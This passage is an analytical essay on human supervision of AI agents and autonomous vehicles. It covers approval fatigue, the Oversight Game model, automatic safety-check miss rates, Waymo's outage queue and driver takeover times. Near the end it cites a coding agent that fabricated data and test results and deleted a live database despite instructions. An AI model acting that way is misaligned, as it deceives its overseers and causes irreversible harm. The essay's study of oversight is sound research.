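The person using an agent wants the task finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than she can check them, so she relies on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. Because she does less of the work herself, she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to notice mistakes. In 1983, Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for rare failures as a system works better.

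Training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training on their approvals rewards confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review harder. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this loop is possible but do not claim to have observed it.

They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that good tools help, but point out that explanations also take up the user's attention and can increase misplaced trust.

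The paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment. Its case is strongest on inattention, which the planted commands also demonstrate. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is more indirect. One cited study measured brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, a very different task from approving database commands. The argument still raises a problem for any company that automates its routine approvals, because its engineers will face only rare and difficult requests, with little recent practice.

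### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, ask how an agent and a human could learn to use oversight only where it is needed. At each step, the agent chooses to act or ask, and at the same moment the human chooses to trust or oversee. Her choice matters only if the agent asks:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
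|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | Proposed action goes ahead | Human can keep or replace the action, or shut the agent down |

In the game, the human cannot override an agent that chooses to act. The researchers designed it this way to study what would lead an agent to defer voluntarily, so the game provides no evidence about stop commands.

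Their main theorem gives two conditions under which more autonomy for the agent does not harm the human. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game. In such a game, whenever one player changes its own behaviour, its gain or loss equals the change in a single score that both players share. The human's total result is then the shared score plus a private part that depends only on what the agent does.

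The second condition, the "ask-burden assumption", is that the private part of the human's payoff does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking, which means that being asked has no separate value for her. If both conditions hold, then whenever the agent benefits from acting instead of asking, doing so cannot leave the human worse off.

The proof takes two steps. Suppose the agent gains 3 points by acting instead of asking. By the first condition, the shared score also rises by 3. If the human's private part rises by 1 because she is spared a question, she gains 4 overall. But if being asked was worth 5 to her, her private part falls by 5, so she loses 2 overall and the guarantee fails. That could happen if the questions kept her informed enough to take over later. This is a realistic worry, given Mitchell and colleagues' concern about supervisors losing track of what an agent is doing.

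A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then almost obvious, because anything that benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. The hard part is defining which actions are unsafe and making sure the agent pursues that reward.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the rewards differ. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ at each step, acting instead of asking could cost the human as much as

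> 4κ ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99 and κ at just 0.1, the limit is 40. In the researchers' first experiment, the penalty for a dangerous action was 50 and the cost of a question 0.1, so a difference no bigger than the cost of one question would make the guarantee nearly worthless over a long task.

Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a grid, then added lava at three places on its route. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so it intervened by choosing a safe move at random. After further training, the pair reached the goal without touching lava, and the agent's rate of asking and the human's rate of overseeing had each fallen from about 50% to 28.2%.

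The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant had to use tools such as email or payment services, often with incomplete instructions. The researchers trained two copies of a language model on 114 scenarios, one as the agent and one as the human, and tested them on the other 30. The agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the "human" chose to oversee in 99.8% of risky situations and 2.7% of safe ones.

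These rates are impressive, but dangerous situations were common in the scenarios. If only 1 situation in 200 were dangerous, an agent with the same rates would send about 175 requests in 4,000 situations, and only 11% of them would be warranted.

The lay summary of *The Oversight Game* motivates the work with the claim that a human who is asked too often will stop giving useful answers. The paper's model leaves this effect out. Each question carries a fixed penalty, and the human's choice depends on the current situation, not on how many questions she has already answered. Having a language model play the human doesn't reproduce the effect either. The experiments show that two programs can learn to coordinate, but tests with real supervisors are still needed.

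### Remedies

Requests can be graded to show how likely danger is, instead of all looking alike. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested this in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, using colours or spoken phrases to show how probable a problem was. Participants did a tracking task while watching for signals. The graded alarms could help them divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

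Suppose the payments agent labels 30 of its 218 requests "likely" and the rest "possible", and 15 of the 19 warranted requests are in the "likely" group. Half of that group then deserve a refusal, so the engineer has good reason to read them carefully. But she may ignore the "possible" group, which contains the other four warranted requests. Grading also requires accurate probabilities, and the language models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were often overconfident.

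Grouping small questions lets the engineer judge related steps together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes how some products ask users to approve a plan before work starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, so they seem to read the plans. Many of those rejections are probably about the approach rather than a danger, and the agent may not follow a plan after it is approved.

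Grouping requests suits routine work better than emergencies. With ten minutes left, the agent can combine three questions into one call, but it can't hold an urgent question until the others are ready. The company could send routine questions in a daily list and reserve the phone for requests with a deadline. The engineer would then have a reason to take a call seriously before she heard what it was about.

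A company can plant test requests to check whether a supervisor is still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and using missed ones to trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. Anthropic's testers would have caught one or two planted requests in ten, and a careful reviewer perhaps nine, so ten tests can expose a serious problem. Adding twenty planted requests to the 218 would also raise the share deserving refusal from 9% to 16%, giving the engineer more reason to read them. Nobody has shown how much this improves the decisions of people supervising AI agents. She might also dismiss a real emergency as a test, so the company should plant requests only in routine work and never by urgent phone call.

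The most promising remedy is to stop asking about actions that can do little lasting harm. An agent can work without approval inside a sandbox, which limits the damage its mistakes can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. The same cut would leave 35 of the 218 requests, and more than half of those would be warranted if only needless requests were removed.

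*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends choosing which actions need a human decision based on their risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The payments agent could test a repair on a copy of the database without asking, but would need approval to overwrite the original. The agent should also say in its request whether the engineer can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes.

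Someone competent has to set these boundaries. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users let its programming agent run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises allowing specific commands instead. Yan's third group wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action individually. The company should therefore have its engineers agree on firm rules for particular actions and use "ask" only where the answer depends on the circumstances.

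### The cost of asking less

A stricter threshold always risks more missed requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this trade-off in a system that checks an agent's actions automatically. A fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Both miss rates are rough because the sample included only 52 dangerous actions.

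In the real product, a blocked agent usually looks for a safer method, and a person takes over approvals only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Suppose instead that every block went to an engineer as a request, and that 1 action in 200 was dangerous. Out of 4,000 actions, the first check alone would send her 357 requests, 5% of them warranted, and miss about one dangerous action. Both checks together would send her 32 or 33 requests, about half of them warranted, and miss three or four dangerous actions.

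If she caught 13.6% of the dangerous actions in the long list, as Anthropic's testers did, she would need to catch only 15.3% in the short list to stop as many. She would probably catch more than that. But if she read every request carefully and caught 95% in either list, she would stop about two more dangerous actions with the long list. Anthropic accepts that its automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it doesn't replace careful review of high-stakes systems.

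Data from real use give some support for fewer prompts. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks. The comparison is uncertain because people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

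The company is also likely to notice needless requests more than missed ones, because engineers complain about needless requests, while a missed request leaves no trace until something goes wrong. The pressure is therefore always to have the agent ask less. Checking a random sample of unflagged actions would hardly help. With both checks in place, only about one unflagged action in 1,200 would be dangerous, so a sample of 100 would probably contain none. It would be more useful to give the agent test tasks in which it should ask and count how often it doesn't.

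## Many requests and few supervisors

Suppose the company runs twelve agents instead of one, each repairing a different database, and a network fault stops them all at once. They call the engineer in the same minute, each with ten minutes left before its deadline. If a call takes two minutes, she finishes five in time. The other seven get no answer they can use, and the last waits 22 minutes, even though every agent asked in good time about something that mattered. A channel that works for one agent can therefore fail for many, because an emergency that makes one agent call is likely to make the others call too.

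### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage, a car may also request confirmation of its choice from a remote assistant. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced "a concentrated spike" in these requests, and the assistants fell behind.

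At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars had handled the early stages of the outage without much trouble. According to The Voice of San Francisco, he said that requests built up as the outage continued into the evening, and that some cars stayed at junctions while they waited for a reply. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo said it suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

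The filing counts 1,593 stoppages, defined as stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted each stop as a separate vehicle. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice that just over 800 cars had entered the outage area, which would mean about two stops each. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, people had to retrieve the car by hand.

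At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's phone line for such problems was also overloaded. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that city staff called it 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor, who had an executive's contact details, got through almost immediately.

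Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account partly supports him. The company adopted the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and says they worked in smaller outages. They could fail on 20 December without anything breaking, because the fleet had grown and the outage affected hundreds of cars at once.

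Waymo has since updated its cars to give them information about regional outages, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had given hotline dispatchers more training and was creating a triage system for operational problems. It declined to say how long its stopped cars had obstructed traffic, but the definition of a stoppage implies that they stood still for at least 53 hours in total. It also declined to say how many assistants it has per vehicle in operation or when it would have more capacity for emergencies.

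### What the Senate inquiry found

In a letter responding to Senator Markey's inquiry, Waymo said that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, though not all the vehicles are driving at once. Each assistant answers a request, usually within seconds, and then returns to a shared pool rather than watching particular cars.

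Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars request help. All seven companies refused to disclose that rate, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo called the figures trade secrets. It also argued that the raw number of requests is not material, because the cars resolve the vast majority of them before an assistant answers and software improvements keep reducing requests per mile.

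This argument is reasonable for ordinary days. Waymo says it uses detailed records of requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. But a plan based on past demand can be accurate for months and still leave too few people on duty for the first large power cut.

The companies did give some figures for network delay, the time a message takes to travel one way between vehicle and assistant:

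- Waymo reported a median of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines.
- May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds on average and 500 at worst.
- Nuro reported 200 milliseconds.
- Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the assistant and 80 in the other direction.
- Zoox reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds.

Markey's office found no federal standard for these delays and no research on how much delay makes remote assistance unsafe, so each company in effect sets its own limit. His report treats the differences between companies' delays as a serious risk. These differences can matter when an assistant is looking at a moving scene, but they had little to do with the San Francisco stoppages. Each stoppage lasted at least 480 times as long as Waymo's slower network delay. The time from request to answer in the busiest hour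 would be a more useful figure, but Waymo says only that the average is "a matter of seconds".

### How a queue outgrows its staff

A small calculation shows how quickly such a service can fall behind. Its request rates and answering times are assumed, because the companies keep the real ones secret.

Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, for a total of 50 requests a minute. If each request takes an assistant one minute, 70 assistants can answer 70 a minute. If requests arrive independently, fewer than one in a hundred has to wait. Anyone who tested the service on a normal day would conclude that it had more assistants than it needed.

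Now 800 of the cars drive into an area without power, and each sends a request every seven minutes. Together they send about 114 requests a minute and the other 2,200 cars send about 37, so the total is roughly 150. The backlog grows by 80 a minute. After ten minutes, 800 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about 11 minutes for an assistant. If demand then falls back to 50 a minute, the assistants can reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute, so clearing it takes another 40 minutes.

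The calculation overstates the number of requests, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't drive on to the next dark signal and ask again. If each car sends its next request only after its last one is answered, the wait levels off at about 13 minutes, but about 520 of the 800 cars would be standing still at any moment.

Waymo argues that its cars need less help each year, but fewer ordinary requests make the fleet safer only if the company doesn't cut its emergency capacity as its everyday workload falls. Suppose each car ordinarily needs help once every two hours instead of once an hour, and the company halves its staff to 35. On a normal day the assistants are as busy as before. In the power cut, about 133 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer only 35 of them, so after ten minutes a new request waits 28 minutes instead of 11.

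### Several agents sharing one person

A queueing model like this takes the number of requests as given. In practice, a system can often look for the answer itself or do something else while it waits. What it should do depends on how many other systems need the same supervisor. Wang and colleagues extend their single-agent model to this case.

The agents can still search, work, and ask or withdraw questions, but they now share one person, who answers at most one question per period and only if she is available. The aim is to minimise the total penalty for delays, searches, notifications and answers across all agents, with delays to urgent tasks counting for more.

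The model gives the number of failed searches after which an agent should ask. For an agent with no other work left, it also gives the number after which the agent should stop searching even though its question is still unanswered.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 4% after four, and 2% after five. A successful search would spare the person from answering, which costs 1, and spare the agent an expected wait of two periods, which costs 2. A search costs 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 3.3%. An agent that has already asked should therefore stop searching after five failures.

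The limit on searches before asking can be higher, as with the limit of six when a notification costs 60, because a successful search would also make the notification unnecessary.

### Why a fixed order of priority fails

With several agents, the obvious approach is to score each question by its urgency and the chance that the agent will find the answer itself, and then have the person take the highest score first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score always gives the best order. Their example has three tasks:

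| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The person is always available, and one search shows whether the records contain the answer. A search costs 0.01, sending a question costs 0.05, and getting it answered costs another 0.05.

With only A and B, the person should answer A first. B searches during the first period, which costs 5 in delays and 0.11 in fees. There is a 90% chance that B finds nothing and needs the person next, which costs another 1.1. The expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 6.10. Answering B first would cost slightly more, 6.135, because it has a 25% chance of leaving A, the urgent task, waiting.

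Adding C reverses the order. If the person answers A first, B and C will probably both need her afterwards, and the expected total is 7.65. If she answers B while A searches, A will probably find its own answer and leave her free for C, which lowers the expected total to 7.36. A and B themselves haven't changed, so a score based only on each task's own details can't produce both orders.

### Pricing the person's attention

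It is possible to calculate the best plan for every combination of tasks, but the work grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut, the Pairwise Coordination Policy:

1. Work out the lowest achievable cost of each task if it had the person to itself.
2. Work out the lowest cost of each pair of tasks when the two share her. The increase over their separate costs is the price of sharing.
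3. Add the separate costs and all the pair prices to estimate the future cost of any situation.
4. In each period, choose the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

For example, suppose two agents can only wait for a supervisor who is free half the time, and each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. She should answer the more urgent question first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the supervisor adds a penalty of 2. For 48 tasks, the method requires 48 calculations for single tasks and 1,128 for pairs. With these done in advance, it makes each decision in about 44 milliseconds.

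In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible plan. Its cost was 18% lower than when every agent asked without searching, and 29% lower than when each agent did its other work, searched once and then asked. Its advantage over a version that ignored the effect of sharing grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48, because more agents were waiting for each answer.

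A trial with language-model agents choosing suppliers gave weaker evidence. When the scripted "human" was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the policy saved 11.2% on average compared with ignoring the effect of sharing. The saving varied widely between the ten groups tested, so its size is uncertain, although the mathematical model predicted a similar 9.4%. When the "human" was always available and searching was still expensive, the policy cost exactly the same as ignoring the effect of sharing.

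An agent that can withdraw its question has less reason to search before asking. In one example, the option to withdraw lowers the best achievable cost only from 3.60 to 3.55 and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. This is worthwhile for an agent with a supervisor to itself, but in an overloaded queue the extra answer delays somebody else. Agents that can withdraw questions should therefore also face some penalty for the attention each question takes. Waymo's cars in effect already withdraw questions, since they resolve most of them before an assistant replies, but in a power cut the source of the uncertainty doesn't go away while the car waits.

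Wang and colleagues assume that every answer and every successful search is correct. This is optimistic, since an assistant gave a wrong answer about the Austin school bus, and a supervisor working through a backlog is likely to make more mistakes than usual. The model also starts with a fixed set of tasks, and the information missing from one is unrelated to what is missing from the others. But in San Francisco new requests kept arriving, and most of them seem to have had the same cause. The model is a good argument for having one program coordinate all the questions a person receives, but it doesn't include a way to answer many of them at once.

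### Choosing whom to answer first

When there are more requests than anyone can answer, taking them in order of arrival can waste the answers people give. In the earlier example of a queue receiving 150 requests a minute, suppose an answer is useful only if an assistant picks up the request within five minutes. From about nine minutes into the surge, every request that reaches the front of the queue is already too old. All 70 assistants are busy, but none of their answers helps. If the software discards expired requests, the assistants can still give 70 useful answers a minute.

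Sorting by deadline has a similar weakness under overload, because the assistants would keep picking up requests with only seconds left, which they can't finish in time. The software should first remove the requests that nobody can answer before the deadline, and then rank the others by the harm that a missed answer would cause. Suppose 30 of the 150 requests each minute come from cars blocking a junction. If assistants take these first, the blocking cars hardly wait. The other 120 requests share the remaining capacity of 40 a minute, so most of those cars must rely on their fallback.

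Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would, though he says this is speculation about Waymo. His stronger evidence is that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first. Here too, the right order depends on the whole group of requests, since a car with a minor question may need an answer first if it is blocking five others.

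A stopped car may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance several vehicles back. People who can see the problem need a way to reach staff that the cars' requests can't delay. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, which suggests that the hotline was not separate enough from the cars' requests. Under California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, operators must let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds, starting 1 July 2026. To meet that limit during a surge, a company would have to reserve some staff for the hotline even while hundreds of cars were waiting.

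### One answer for many questions

If 100 of the 150 requests each minute are about the same dark traffic signals, a person can answer them all with one message to the whole fleet. That leaves 50 requests a minute, which 70 assistants can handle. This remedy needs the fewest resources, and Waymo's update appears to use the same idea by sending cars information about a regional outage.

A mistake in a shared answer reaches every car. If assistants are wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 separate answers will include about 20 errors, while a single shared answer has a 2% chance of being wrong for all 1,000 cars. The average number of errors is the same, but all the cars are much more likely to get a wrong answer at once. Since one message replaces hundreds of answers, the company can easily spare a second person to check it.

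A shared answer should also cover only the fact that the cars have in common, such as "the signals in this district have no power". Each car must still check that its own junction is clear. The payments engineer could tell all twelve agents that the network has failed and will be down until 03:00, but she should not tell them all to switch to their backups, because some of the copies may not be sound.

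### Reserve staff and smaller fleets

Extra people help most if they start early. In the queue example, the company needs 150 assistants to keep up, more than twice its usual number. Suppose it can call in another 100. If they start after two minutes, 160 requests are waiting, and the backlog takes eight minutes to clear. If they start after ten minutes, 800 requests are waiting, and the backlog takes 40 minutes to clear.

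Few off-duty workers could start within two minutes, so reserve staff must already be at work on tasks they can interrupt. Jain told the San Francisco hearing that Waymo has systems to make more assistants available as demand rises. His colleague Sam Cooper could not say how many people the company had added for surges.

A company can also reduce the number of systems that might send requests. Zoox wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time, and that it will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more assistants or move work to another centre if necessary. Waymo suspended its service during the power cut but did not immediately cancel trips in progress, because its procedure was to get riders to their destinations. In the example, removing half of the 800 cars from the dark area would cut demand from about 150 requests a minute to 94. That is still more than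 70 people can answer, so the company would need to remove the cars before the queue formed or use a shared answer as well.

### Waiting without blocking others

No matter how well a company does these things, some requests will go unanswered, and the outcome depends on what each system does while it waits. A single car that stops at a junction until somebody replies is a small nuisance, but hundreds doing the same can block the roads that emergency crews and retrieval teams need.

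Aurora's Interiano told Markey that if no assistant responds, for whatever reason, a truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. That covers a long queue as well as a lost connection. Waymo's letter says that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with assistants or can't keep a stable connection, but it doesn't say that they do the same when an answer is slow. On 20 December, many of its cars probably had a working connection but no assistant free to answer. A car should therefore start a timer when it sends a request and move out of the way if no answer arrives in time, whatever the cause.

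Where there is room, it would be even better for the car to pull over before requesting help. At the kerb, it can wait ten minutes without delaying an ambulance, so its request can safely go to the back of the queue.

Software agents can block one another too. A payments agent may lock a table so that nothing else can change it during the repair. If it keeps the lock while it waits for the engineer, another agent that needs the table will be blocked and call her as well, which lengthens the queue the first agent is waiting in. An agent should finish or undo its current step and release the table before it calls.

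## How long a person needs before taking over

An engineer who answers an agent's call in time may still not be ready to act on it. Suppose a payments agent tells her that it can't finish a repair and she must do so herself. She can open her laptop and type a command within a minute, but she needs longer to work out which command to type, because she has to find out which records the agent has moved, what it has changed and what it was about to do. If the channel allows only for the time she needs to respond, she will be given control before she knows enough to use it.

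Most measurements of how long people need to take over come from research on partly automated cars. These cars drive themselves on suitable roads while the driver reads or watches a film, but the driver must take the wheel when the car requests it before reaching a situation it can't handle. The time budget runs from the request until the car reaches that situation, and the takeover time runs from the request until the driver acts.

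### Acting before understanding

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, identifies two ways of measuring takeover time. Some researchers measure how long drivers take to put their hands on the wheel, but this varies little between situations and may be partly a reflex. Others measure the time to the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. The second measure is better, but it still doesn't show whether drivers know what is around them.

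In a 2013 simulator experiment reported in *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues had 32 BMW employees ride in an automated car at 120 km/h on a motorway while doing a visual task on a screen. The researchers told participants that the automation was flawless and needed no watching. Then the vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the car warned the driver with a tone and an icon. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before impact and half had 7. Another 17 people drove the same route by hand, with no warning. After exclusions, the analysis covered 28 drivers who took over and 13 who drove by hand.

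| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after a takeover | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given 5 seconds' warning reacted sooner than those given 7, but not better. Three of the 15 stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Drivers given 7 seconds waited 1.0 to 1.4 seconds longer before acting, which left them 0.6 to 1.0 seconds more for the manoeuvre. They still braked and swerved about three times as hard as people who had been driving all along. The groups were too small to show whether the longer warning made the manoeuvre smoother.

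In both groups, most drivers who changed lanes didn't look over their shoulder first. They had control of the car within about three seconds, but without checking their blind spot they couldn't be sure it was safe to move over, even though the next lane was empty in the simulation.

### What makes people faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, but averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown, of which they used about a third.

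The table gives average differences from studies that compared two conditions directly.

| Condition | Effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |
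| Vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, anticipation, sound and vibration each come from at most five studies. In a broader statistical model by Zhang and colleagues, sound saves only about half a second, and adding vibration saves roughly another third of a second.

In an experiment by Yoon and others, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, drivers took about 2.5 seconds to respond to a visual signal alone and about 2 seconds to respond to any two of sound, vibration and a visual signal. They responded no faster to all three. An agent that needs the engineer should therefore make her phone ring and vibrate, because she may never see a message that only appears on a screen.

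Zhang and colleagues grouped spoken warnings with tones, so their results don't show which works better. A tone can attract attention in a fraction of a second, while speech takes longer but can explain what is wrong, so using a tone first and then speech seems sensible. Signals that indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers respond faster. They may have helped drivers choose a better manoeuvre, but the analysis did not measure this.

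Drivers also take longer to resume control when they are not under time pressure, by a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds according to Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*. Some use the time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A designer who aims for the shortest possible takeover time may therefore discourage the checks that make a takeover safe.

All these averages probably understate how long drivers need. Most of the studies had each participant take over more than once, and people are about a second faster the second time. Researchers also leave out anyone who never responds, since they have no takeover time to record. Drivers on real roads responded faster, averaging 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, but they were probably watching the road as part of their job.

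### How much time to allow

Liang and colleagues propose a simple formula:

> time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver's first input, with some allowance for a wrong prediction. Earlier studies recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting the takeover times in those studies leaves an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. So a driver would need two to three times as long after the first input as before it.

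That ratio may be too low. In eight of the eleven studies they list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tried, so a longer one might have been better. No single figure will suit every road either. One study found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

Liang and colleagues also argue that results get worse again when the time budget is much too long, partly because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Their source for the false-alarm explanation is Huang and Pitts, whose own experiment compared only 4 and 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues' curve is a hypothesis, and they propose experiments to test it.

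A time budget based on the average is also too short for the slowest people. Takeover times have a long tail, and crashes depend on those slow takeovers. In the payments example, the engineer takes four minutes on average to answer her phone. If the agent allows her four minutes, it will fail to reach her in time on 37% of nights. It must allow twelve minutes to reach her on 95% of nights.

### Taking over a conversation

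An engineer's takeover is more like one in customer service than one in driving, because the person taking over has to read a record of what the AI has already done. The Alibaba experiment tested customer service takeovers in real work for 17 days in August 2024. In it, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled their simpler chats, while 345 others handled all their chats without it.

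*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* sorts the 11,069 supervised chats by what prompted the takeover and matches each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group handled from start to finish. The table shows the differences. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, and a repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days.

| What prompted the takeover | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
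|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's technical limits | 4,879 | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| The customer's mood | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker's own decision | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 3,874 | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

This section converts the paper's logarithmic estimates of duration into true percentages. The paper treats the estimates themselves as percentages, so it gives the increase for mood-triggered takeovers as 40.8% instead of 50%.

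Stepping in unasked has a clear advantage over waiting until the customer is annoyed for duration and repeat contacts, but not for ratings. The 0.4-point rating gap has a margin of error of about 0.5, so it could be chance. Ratings fell nearly as much in chats that the agent finished alone as in the mood-triggered ones, although customers were no more likely to make contact again. Some of the fall may therefore reflect dislike of the agent's manner rather than a failure to solve the problem.

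Timing is a likely reason for the difference. Judging by the averages, the agent had exchanged about seven rounds of messages with the customer before a mood-triggered takeover, but only three or four before the other kinds. The workers also put less effort into these late takeovers, sending 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 in the others, and offering fewer solutions. The paper suggests that they saw little chance of rescuing the chat. Their pay may also have mattered, because for these simpler chats it depended on the number completed, not their quality.

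The experiment assigned the agent to workers at random, but not the reason for a takeover. The software flagged a chat because the customer was already unhappy, whereas the customer in the matched chat could have been content. Part of the 0.93-point fall would therefore have occurred no matter when the worker took over. Workers who stepped in unasked may also have chosen chats they thought they could save.

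Because there is no physical danger, researchers can run such a test on real work and at a larger scale than any driving experiment could. The results are good evidence that a supervisor's effort depends on the state of the work when she receives it. They are much weaker evidence of how many seconds she needs, because an unhappy customer could write again and a slow reply injured nobody. The loss of effort might not occur in other kinds of work either, since an engineer who could still save the payments run might try harder as things got worse.

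### When errors come in clusters

If early takeovers work better, the supervisor needs a sign to step in before the damage is obvious, and the agent's recent errors may provide one. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2025 case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit fabricated data and test results, then deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes.

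One model assumes that each error temporarily makes further errors more likely. For example, an agent may try to open a file in the wrong place and then draw a false conclusion from the failure. At any moment, the error rate is a constant baseline plus a contribution from each past error, and these contributions fade with time. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process.

As an invented example, suppose an agent normally makes one error an hour. Each error raises that rate by three an hour, and the increase halves every ten minutes. The chance of an error in the next ten minutes is normally 15%, but it is 51% just after two errors ten minutes apart, and falls to 21% if half an hour then passes without another. The agent's work might look equally good at all three moments, but the case for taking over is much stronger just after the second error.

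Yan and colleagues tested this assumption on two sets of records. The first held 163 sessions by coding agents, and the researchers set aside 78 of these, which contained 52 errors, for testing. A model that used the timing of past errors predicted new ones better than a model that didn't. The gain was roughly equivalent to assigning each error 20% more probability. Predictions also improved on the second set, which held 9,017 decisions by agents under conflicting goals. The researchers call both analyses exploratory, partly because the error labels are provisional.

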